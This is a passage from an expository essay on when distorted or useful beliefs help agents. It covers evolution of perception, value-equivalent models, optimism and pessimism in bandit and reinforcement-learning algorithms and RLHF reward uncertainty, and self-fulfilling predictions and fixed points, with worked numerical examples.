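An agent may also lack the memory or attention to represent everything. Some researchers have argued that natural selection then favours perceptions that are useful instead of true. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021) support this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare an animal that first estimates the true state of the world with one that chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. The second animal consistently does better.

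Suppose red berries have a 40 per cent chance of being ripe, a 30 per cent chance of being unripe and a 30 per cent chance of being rotten. Ripe berries are worth 5 and the others nothing, while nuts are always worth 4. An animal that acts on the most likely state of the world treats the berries as ripe, chooses them and gets 2 on average. An animal that compares expected payoffs chooses the nuts and gets 4.

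The first animal does worse because it ignores its uncertainty after making its best guess. An animal with an accurate credence in each possibility would also choose the nuts. The second animal needs those probabilities, or something equivalent, to know that the berries are worth 2 on average. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that distorted credences are better than accurate ones.

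Another objection to *Fitness Beats Truth* is that animals need accurate perceptions for some tasks. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that vision requires an accurate internal model of the space around the animal. This seems right for an animal that uses the same sense of space to find food, avoid obstacles and get home, because a distortion that helped with one task could easily interfere with another.

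*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that shows why the number of tasks matters. The world is equally likely to be in any of four states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent may be able to tell only some of them apart, and it answers each question as well as it can. The table shows how often it is right.

| What the agent can tell apart | Information kept | First digit | Second digit | Whether the digits differ |
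|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first digit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything except 00 from 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| All four states | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If only the first digit matters, the agent with 1 bit of information does better than the one with 1.5 bits, because it keeps the distinction that matters. But if all three questions matter equally, the agent with 1.5 bits is right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the agent with 1 bit. Good's theorem implies that losing a distinction never helps in itself.

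Discarding a distinction can help an agent if keeping it reduces the agent's payoff. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each bit kept subtracts 0.1. If only the first of two binary digits matters, an agent that keeps just that digit gets 0.9, while one that keeps both gets 0.8. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) similarly treats both perceptual errors and information processing as reducing an organism's fitness. As processing becomes more efficient, the organism does best to make finer distinctions. Both cases violate Good's assumption that thinking doesn't reduce the payoff.

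None of these agents needs a distorted belief. An agent that knows only that the first digit is 0 can consider 00 and 01 equally likely, which is what its evidence supports.

### Models that get only the value right

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, raises the same problem. Some of these systems learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. In 2020 Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a small model should be accurate about whatever affects the value of the system's plans and may ignore the rest.

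Their definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates the value of being in a state from the next reward and the value of the states that could follow. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that the next state is s′, and γ discounts future value. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

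A value-equivalent model can be false. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route takes 10 minutes a quarter of the time, 20 minutes half the time and 30 minutes a quarter of the time. A simpler model predicts that it always takes 20 minutes. If the robot's only goal is to minimise its average travel time, the two models are equivalent, and both correctly rank this route above one that always takes 22 minutes.

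But if the robot's goal changes to arriving within 25 minutes, the simpler model predicts that both routes will always be fast enough, but the usual route is late a quarter of the time. Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models remain equivalent to the true one as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model is left.

In a 2021 follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues considered models that only have to get the long-run value of every policy right. Several models may do this, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. They argued that MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, learns roughly this kind of model. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but its training doesn't require it to predict what the board or screen will look like.

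Later work found limits to this approach. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reported that MuZero's model was unreliable for policies unlike those it had trained on, which limited how much further planning could improve its play. In 2025 Voelcker and colleagues showed that the usual training method for such models doesn't always find the correct model and values. They also found that a model without randomness can predict values accurately, but representing the randomness correctly still has advantages.

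The delivery robot could save just as much memory without the false model by storing the fact that the usual route takes 20 minutes on average. This would be enough to choose the route that is faster on average. If the goal changed to arriving within 25 minutes, the robot would lack the information it needed, but it could recognise this and time a few more journeys, whereas with the false model it would have no reason to check.

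## Optimism and pessimism built into reinforcement learning

A delivery robot that always takes the route with the best average time so far may never discover a faster one, because it stops trying any route whose first few journeys were slow. The same problem arises throughout reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Many algorithms deal with it by overrating options they have little data on. Algorithms that can learn only from a fixed set of records often underrate such options instead.

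### Trying what might be good

In the simplest version of the problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from the same few options. Each option gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret is how much reward it can expect to lose by not always choosing the best option.

An agent that overrates an option chooses it, gets poor results and corrects its estimate, but an agent that underrates an option avoids it and never gets the results that would correct the estimate. So it makes sense to treat a poorly known option as if it were as good as the data allow. Trying it then either yields a high reward or shows that the option is worse than assumed.

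Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a simple rule of this kind, UCB1. After trying every option once, the agent always picks the option with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the number of choices the agent has made in total, and n is the number of times it has chosen this option. The second term is an optimism bonus. Suppose option A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and option B has averaged 0.25 over 4. The scores are

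A: 0.60 + √(2 ln 104 / 100) ≈ 0.90

B: 0.25 + √(2 ln 104 / 4) ≈ 1.77

so the agent tries B. If B goes on averaging 0.25, the agent will choose it about 19 times in a row before A's score is higher again. Those trials lose it about 6.7 in total. But four trials are weak evidence, and if B's true average is 0.80, the agent will gain 0.20 from each later choice of B.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n trials falls short of the true average by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). When a equals the bonus, this limit is 1/t⁴, which is less than one in 100 million when t is 104. So an option's score is very unlikely to be below its true average, and the agent rarely gives up on a good option for long.

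Auer and colleagues proved an upper limit on UCB1's regret that holds after any number of choices. For two options whose averages differ by 0.35, the limit is about 212 after 10,000 choices and 317 after a million. If an agent always chose the worse option, its regret would be 3,500 and 350,000. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices, so other algorithms can improve on UCB1 only by a constant factor.

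An agent can also get this result without overrating its options. It can usually choose the option with the best average and occasionally pick one at random, less and less often over time. Auer and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for this method. In their simulations, it almost always did best when they had tuned it well, but its performance quickly got worse when they hadn't.

### Optimism about a whole environment

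An older trick is to start with estimates that are too high. Suppose three options always pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent always picks the option with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with the payoff it receives. If all the estimates start at 1, every option pays less than its estimate, so the agent tries all three and then settles on the best. If they start at 0, it tries the first option, gets 0.2, and never tries another.

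In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) applied the idea to environments where an action also affects what the agent can do next. Their agent begins with a "fictitious model" in which every action in every state yields the highest possible reward forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that part of the model with what it has observed.

The agent always follows the best plan according to this model. If the plan uses only familiar actions, the model is roughly right about it, and no other plan can be much better in reality because the model overrates everything unfamiliar. If the plan leads to an unfamiliar action, the agent learns something, and the number of unfamiliar actions is limited. Brafman and Tennenholtz used this argument to prove that the agent will very probably come close to the best possible average reward. The time it needs grows polynomially,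 rather than exponentially, with the number of states and actions.

The guarantee is a poor guide to how fast R-max learns in practice. Rao and Whiteson point out that R-max often performs poorly because it chooses randomly in each state until it has enough data.

UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, is less extreme. It keeps ordinary averages of what it has seen, works out which models of the environment are plausible given those averages, and plans with the most favourable one. The benefit of the doubt that an action gets shrinks gradually as the agent tries it more often. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is no more than

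34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, which is the average time it takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy. Regret per step falls towards zero because the total grows roughly with the square root of T. For R-max, Jaksch and colleagues could derive only a limit that grows with T to the power of two-thirds.

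These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ at 0.05, the limit stays above the total available reward for about the first 1.1 billion steps. The algorithm may learn much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

The diameter also has to be finite, which means that the agent can recover from any mistake. If one action would break the delivery robot for good, no policy could return it to a working state afterward. An optimistic robot would still try the action, because it looks as promising as any other untried action.

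### Where optimism wastes effort

An optimistic agent considers how good an option might be and ignores what trying it could reveal about the others. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows how much this can matter.

Suppose each option is made from ingredients X and Y, whose values the agent doesn't know. Option 1 is one unit of X, option 2 is one unit of Y, and option 3 is 0.99 units of X with 0.02 units of Y. X is worth 1 per unit and Y is worth nothing, so the options are worth 1, 0 and 0.99. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

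Option 3 would beat option 1 only if Y were worth more than half as much as X. The agent can quickly find out whether it is by trying option 2, which measures Y directly. Comparing options 1 and 3 instead takes tens of thousands of trials, because the difference is only 0.01 and the data are very noisy. But an optimistic agent soon learns that option 2 gives almost no reward, so it seldom tries it again.

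In the long run, the lowest achievable regret is about 8 times the logarithm of the number of choices made. Without option 2, it would be 200 times that logarithm. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no algorithm based on optimism reaches the best rate in problems like this, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of the same problem in which methods that also consider information did much better than a standard optimistic one.

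### Exploring from honest credences

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without overrating any option. The agent draws one possible world at random according to its credences, does what would be best in that world, and updates on the result. Its chance of choosing an option therefore equals its credence that the option is best.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the usual version of Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 or 1, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If A has succeeded 60 times in 100 and B once in 4, as in the UCB1 example, the agent's credence that B is better is about 0.09, so it tries B about 9 per cent of the time. In a three-option example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the agent would choose the options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent ignores the second option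 because nothing it could plausibly learn there would change its choice.

The agent acts as if the world it has sampled were the real one. Its credences are still based on the evidence, though, and it may sample a different world next time.

An agent with honest credences and unlimited time to think could do better still. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, and a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Many other actions give slightly less than 1. The second action's expected reward is 0, so an agent that considered only the next reward would never try it.

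Over ten rounds, always taking the first action earns 10. Suppose the agent instead tries the second action once and then takes whichever is better. It earns 20 if the second action gives 2, and −2 + 9 = 7 if it doesn't, which is 13.5 on average. The trial is worthwhile even though the agent correctly expects to earn 1 less on that round than it would from the safe action. This is a version of Good's theorem in which the agent gives up some expected reward to get information that is worth more.

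The agent that immediately tries the second action receives 1.5 less reward on average than an agent that knew the answer from the start. Thompson sampling receives 2 less, because it sometimes delays trying the second action when that action is good.

The ideal calculation is easy here but infeasible in most environments. The agent would have to consider everything it might learn, what it would do next in each case, and what it might learn from that. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. So an optimism bonus is best understood as a low-computation substitute for working out the value of information. Thompson sampling is another substitute, with its own weaknesses. Lattimore and Szepesvári's result about X and Y applies to it too.

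### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Optimism works because the agent gets to test the options it overrates. An agent that learns only from old records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, can't run these tests. If it overrates a treatment, it will recommend that treatment, and nothing in the records will correct it.

Choosing the best-looking option makes such errors likely. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the agent measures each once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Each measurement is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With 100 options, the highest averages about 2.51.

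Uneven data make this selection error worse. Suppose the records contain 100 measurements of each of nine options and only one of the tenth. The tenth will look best about 44 per cent of the time, purely because its estimate is the noisiest.

Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state, makes this mistake repeatedly. It updates an action's value using the reward plus the estimated value of the action that looks best in the next state. That estimate tends to be too high, and the error passes back to earlier states. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. With the ten worthless options, a second, independent measurement of the apparent winner averages 0, the correct value. When options differ in value, double Q-learning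 can give estimates that are too low, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action.

This correction removes a bias instead of adding one, so it isn't pessimism. A more direct remedy would be a good prior. Suppose the agent knows that the options' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It should then shrink every measurement to a fifth of its size. The highest of ten measurements would average about 1.72, and the agent would correctly expect that option to be worth about 0.34. An agent with well-founded credences already allows for the selection error and needs no penalty.

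Agents often don't have such a prior, and then a pessimism penalty can protect them. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that each true average has at least a 95 per cent chance of exceeding:

lower bound = average − √(ln 20 / 2n).

Suppose treatment A averages 0.5 over 1,000 cases and treatment B averages 1.0 over two cases. The lower bounds are about 0.46 for A and 0.13 for B, so a pessimistic agent chooses A.

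The evidence alone doesn't support that. If each case is a success or a failure, then after B's two successes an agent that began by treating all success rates as equally likely would expect B to succeed 75 per cent of the time, and would choose it. Whether this is wise depends on the starting credences. If most new treatments fail, two successes should count for less.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out what pessimism can guarantee. For a single choice, let μ be an option's true value, μ̂ its estimate and Γ its penalty, and suppose no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. The agent chooses the option with the highest μ̂ − Γ. Then

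μ(chosen) ≥ μ̂(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ μ̂(best) − Γ(best) ≥ μ(best) − 2Γ(best).

The first and last steps hold because the errors are no larger than the penalties, and the middle step holds because the agent picked the option with the highest penalised estimate. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the option that is actually best. This limit doesn't depend on how many bad options there are or how little data the agent has about them. But if the data hardly cover the best option, its penalty is large and the guarantee is weak.

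For choices with several steps, Jin and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every action and subtracts a penalty, which is the usual optimism bonus with its sign reversed. It then passes the result to the step before. Jin and colleagues prove that for one standard class of environments, no method can have a much better worst case.

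Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds pessimism into training. It lowers the estimated values of actions that look attractive but are rare in the records, and raises the values of actions the records contain. The agent then uses these altered values to choose actions as usual.

### An agent that asks for help

A pessimistic agent that can act in the world has little reason to try anything new, so it may never improve. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe.

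The agent has a credence in each of many possible world models, and updates these credences by Bayes's rule. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their combined credence passes some level, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

| Credence in the model | New action pays | Familiar action pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
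| 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.7 |

At a level of 95 per cent, the agent keeps the first three models. The new action is worth at least 0.8 in all of them, so the agent takes it. At 99 per cent, the agent also keeps the fourth model and stays with the familiar action. Its credences are the same in both cases, and they give the new action an average value of about 0.93.

The agent decides whether to ask for help by sampling a world model and a guess about the mentor's policy from its credences. It asks if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. The mentor then chooses the next action, and the agent learns from the result. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

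They also prove a result about safety. Suppose an event, such as the draining of a reservoir, has never happened. If the designers make the agent pessimistic enough, it very probably won't cause that event unless the mentor does so first. The designers don't have to list the events they are worried about.

This guarantee is attractive for an agent that could do irreversible damage, since optimism is most dangerous in that case. But it assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculations are impossible to carry out in general. Too much pessimism can also be harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which always planning for the worst did more harm than good.

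### Planning as if luck will help

Some optimism gets into reinforcement learning by accident. "Control as inference" methods turn planning into a question about probability. They add to the model an imaginary observation that the agent behaved optimally, and they treat this observation as more probable when the reward is higher. The agent assumes it has made this observation and infers what it must have done.

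Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this works well when actions have certain outcomes. When chance is involved, exact inference gives an action the value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))],

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and E is the average over what that state might be. The exponential gives far too much weight to the best outcome.

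Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 5, and a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 on average. The formula gives it

ln(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 7.7,

so the agent gambles. If all these values were a tenth as large, the formula would give the gamble 0.16 and the safe action 0.5, and the agent would play safe. A change of units shouldn't reverse a choice.

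The mistake is to infer the agent's luck along with its actions. Every lottery winner bought a ticket and had it drawn, but a person can only decide to buy the ticket. In the example, assuming that things went well raises the probability that the gamble succeeded from 0.1 to more than 0.999. As Levine puts it, the agent plans as if it had some control over chance. The remedy is to hold the probabilities of outcomes at their true values and infer only the actions. The agent then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), and the gamble is worth 1 again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

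This optimism is about luck, so it doesn't make the agent explore. Even an agent that knew the odds perfectly would take the gamble every time and be worse off for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that soft Q-learning, a method from this family, also explores badly. In their problem with one unknown action, it usually picked one of the many actions worth slightly less than 1, and its losses grew with the number of those actions.

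### Exploration and caution in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. The reward model only estimates people's preferences, so the problems of bandits and old records both occur here too.

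While people are still comparing answers, optimism can help decide which answers to show them. The algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) collects comparisons between answers from the current model and the previous version, refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far, and adds a bonus based on uncertainty. It then updates the language model using this optimistic estimate.

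Counting how often each option has been tried, as UCB1 does, is little use with language models because almost every long answer is new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates an exploration bonus from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it produces while processing text, so two answers that differ only in wording can count as similar.

A badly designed exploration bonus may have no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) examines a method that gives a bonus to reward models that predict high rewards, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. The paper proves that with the usual form of this penalty, the bonus doesn't change which policies the training can produce. Raising the scores of all answers to a question equally is enough to get the whole bonus. If two answers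 score 0.6 and 0.4, adding 0.3 to both doesn't make either more worth trying.

Once the comparisons are fixed, the danger is selection error. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. If all the answers are equally good, raising N from 10 to 100 only finds a larger mistake by the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore ranks answers by

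r̂(x, y) − λα(x, y),

where r̂ is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, α measures uncertainty about that score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer scores 8.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another scores 8.5 with an uncertainty of 2. If λ is 1, the first wins by 7.5 to 6.5. If λ is 0.2, the second wins by 8.1 to 7.9.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) bases a similar penalty on statistical bounds for the reward estimate. Other work applies pessimism during training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticises standard methods for treating the estimated reward as exact, which leads them to favour an answer with a very slightly higher score even if that score is much less certain. *Information-Theoretic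 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning, and shows that this amounts to pessimism about uncertain rewards.

All these penalties depend on a good measure of uncertainty. If a reward model scores a certain kind of answer wrongly but its estimated uncertainty is low, the penalty will be small where it matters most. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores, and calculating the training reward from that distribution. This separates the reward model's prediction from the choice of how cautious the training should be.

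### Whether a bonus is a belief

In the UCB1 example, option B's score of 1.77 can't be an estimate of its reward, because no reward can be more than 1. The score only determines which option the agent tries next, and the agent still stores B's average reward of 0.25. If it had to bet on B's next reward, it could use the average instead of the score. The threshold objection to error management applies here too, since the agent can act boldly or cautiously on an accurate estimate.

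Some scores even represent the agent's credences accurately. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a method called Bayes-UCB, which scores each option by a high percentile of the agent's credences about it. If A has succeeded 60 times in 100 and B once in 4, their 99th percentiles are about 0.71 and 0.78, so the agent tries B. Its evidence supports the 1 per cent credence it has that B's success rate is above 0.78.

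Other methods alter the estimate itself.

| Method | How it treats unfamiliar options | Where an undistorted estimate remains |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Adds a bonus to the average | In the stored average |
| Optimistic starting values | Starts the estimate too high | Nowhere, until trials correct it |
| R-max | Assumes the highest possible reward | In the parts of the model marked as known |
| UCRL2 | Plans with the most favourable plausible model | In the stored averages |
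| Thompson sampling | Draws a possible world at random | In the credences |
| Jin and colleagues' algorithm | Subtracts a penalty at every step | At the last step only, before the penalty |
| Conservative Q-learning | Trains the values to be low | Nowhere in the learned values |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Judges policies by the worst of the probable models | In the credences |

The difference matters only when the numbers are used for something besides choosing the agent's next action. Suppose the delivery robot estimates 25 minutes for a route it has rarely taken, and an optimism bonus takes off 10. The resulting figure of 15 minutes gives the robot a good reason to try the route, but it would mislead a customer. If the robot stores both numbers, it can tell the customer 25, but if it stores only 15, it in effect has a false belief about the route and will make false promises until it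 has driven the route more often.

Pessimistic values cause the opposite problem, and the error can build up. If a plan has ten steps and the algorithm subtracts 0.1 at each, the value stored for the first step is 1 too low. The plan may still be the right choice, but anyone who used that value to decide whether to fund the whole project might wrongly reject it.

Whether the optimism bonus is separate from the learned values also matters when the agent's situation changes. A robot should be optimistic while it is still learning its routes, but cautious once it is carrying medicine and experiments are too risky. An engineer can remove a separate bonus or reverse its sign, but if the bonus is part of the learned values, the robot may need retraining.

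A separate term is therefore better where it is practical. Building the distortion into the values saves memory and calculation, and it may be the only option in a large neural network, where uncertainty may be hard to measure well. In such cases the false estimate makes up for a limit on the agent, as biased beliefs are supposed to do in error management theory.

The effect of training a language model with penalised rewards is harder to determine. The reward model's estimate and the penalty are both outside the language model, which learns only to give some answers more often than others. If the language model avoids an unusual answer, it may underrate that answer or just have a habit of caution, and we can't tell which from its choice of answers alone.

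## Beliefs and predictions that change what they are about

The delivery robot's estimate of 15 minutes for an unfamiliar route doesn't affect the traffic there, but if a navigation app showed that estimate to thousands of drivers, many would switch to the route and the journey might take half an hour. Other predictions help make themselves true. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, use traffic and video recommendations as examples of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are about. Good's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that believing something doesn't change the facts.

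The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton (1948) illustrates it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton calls the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", in which people react to a prediction in a way that makes it false, as with the navigation app's estimate.

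People who fulfil a prophecy may take the result as proof that they were right all along. Merton describes white trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of the excluded workers were unemployed and took strikers' jobs. This was real evidence for the unionists' belief, but the unionists had helped to produce it. Merton reports that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions began to admit them.

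In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) counts a belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the people involved misunderstand why it is true. British drivers keep to the left because they expect each other to, which makes the expectation true. This doesn't qualify, because the drivers know why it is true.

To find out whether a belief fulfils itself, researchers must change only the belief. Biggs describes how they can give one group of patients a painkiller openly and another the same drug secretly through a drip. Any extra relief in the first group comes from expecting relief. Biggs also describes an operation for angina, a kind of chest pain, that seemed impressively successful until trials with sham surgery showed that it had no physical effect. The first patients had correctly predicted that they would feel better, but they held a useful false belief about the cause.

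### Fixed points

Let p be the predicted probability of an event, and let f(p) be its true probability once people have reacted to the prediction. The prediction is accurate only if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

Suppose that

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If an event's chance of happening rises in a straight line from 20 per cent at a forecast of 0 to 80 per cent at a forecast of 1, the only accurate forecast is 0.5, because 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 will find that the event happens 74 per cent of the time. Changing the forecast to 0.74 lowers that to 64 per cent. Further corrections lead to 0.59, 0.55 and so on, and each leaves 60 per cent of the previous gap to 0.5.

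Some events have several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank run will happen. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. If the newspaper first forecasts 0.5, the true chance becomes 0.476, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 0.1. If it first forecasts 0.7, the true chance becomes 0.718, and corrections raise the forecast to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is fragile because any small error grows with each correction.

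There may also be no accurate forecast. If officials prevent an event whenever its forecast probability is above 0.5, and it is otherwise certain to happen, every forecast is wrong. The table compares these cases with one where the event becomes less likely in proportion to the forecast.

| How the event responds | True chance | Accurate forecasts | Repeated correction from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
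| Weakly self-fulfilling | 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 | Approaches 0.5 |
| Bank run | The formula above | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | Stays at 0.9 |
| Self-defeating | 1 − p | 0.5 | Alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Happens only if the forecast is 0.5 or less | 1 or 0 | None | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

### Whether an accurate public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, replied that a forecaster can allow for this reaction.

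Simon wrote about elections. Suppose that a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate gains 0.2 points for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 52 will be wrong, because the candidate will get 52.4, but a forecast of 52.5 will be correct. If voters favour the underdog instead, and the candidate loses 0.2 points for each point above 50, the accurate forecast is about 51.7.

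The general argument requires only that f is continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when p is 1, because no probability is above 1. A continuous quantity can't pass from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. For forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

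The theorem answers Morgenstern's claim that an accurate public forecast is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how to find one or how to choose between several. In the self-defeating case in the table, 0.5 is accurate, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting the forecast will never reach it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

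Continuity often fails when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that provide extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. Earlier research on public schools in Wisconsin found that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets help, and so make a large difference to their chance of graduating.

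### The climber's leap

The philosopher William James applied a similar idea to people's beliefs about themselves. He described a climber in the Alps who can escape danger only by making a terrible leap. A confident climber will jump well and probably survive, but one who doubts himself will hesitate and fall. James concluded that it is sometimes reasonable to believe something before there is enough evidence for it, because believing it helps make it true.

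James's example can be understood in two ways. Suppose first that the climber's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is his credence that he will succeed. His chance is 80 per cent if he is certain of success, but only 50 per cent if his credence is accurate, which it is only at 0.5. He therefore has a strong practical reason to want to be overconfident, since certainty makes him 30 percentage points more likely to survive.

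Now suppose his chance follows the formula for the bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A climber with a credence of 0.9 is much more likely to survive than one with a credence of 0.1, but both have accurate beliefs. The confident climber gets nearly all the benefit of confidence without believing anything false.

In both cases, the climber's steadiness saves him, and confidence helps only because his steadiness depends on it. If he were disposed to jump without hesitating even when he gave himself only an even chance, he would benefit just as much. Unlike the student, whose confidence motivated her to write a grant application, the climber will jump whatever he believes.

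When there are several fixed points, the climber's evidence about the gap and his own strength doesn't settle which credence he should adopt. On James's view, he may choose according to his hopes. An evidentialist, who thinks people should believe only what their evidence supports, might point out that the climber also has evidence about his nerves. If he usually loses confidence at such moments, he should expect to fall. But this is evidence about which credence he will end up with, and if he managed to become confident, it would no longer show that he was likely to fall. Keeping an open mind doesn't solve the problem either, because a credence of 0.5 would give him a 47.6 per cent chance of success and so would be slightly too high.

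Another answer is to choose the most accurate credence. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. For a credence that matches the true chance, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 at 0.6 but only 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. A climber who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid 0.6, but no reason to prefer probable survival to probable death.

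The best answer seems to be that practical reasons can decide between accurate credences. The climber should want the credence of 0.9, and once he has it, his evidence will support it. But he can't adopt it just by choosing to, so he might have to remember earlier leaps that went well or rely on a companion's encouragement.

### False beliefs that make other beliefs accurate

The philosopher Hilary Greaves made the problem harder in 2013 by asking what people should believe if they care only about accuracy. In one of her cases, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. Each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

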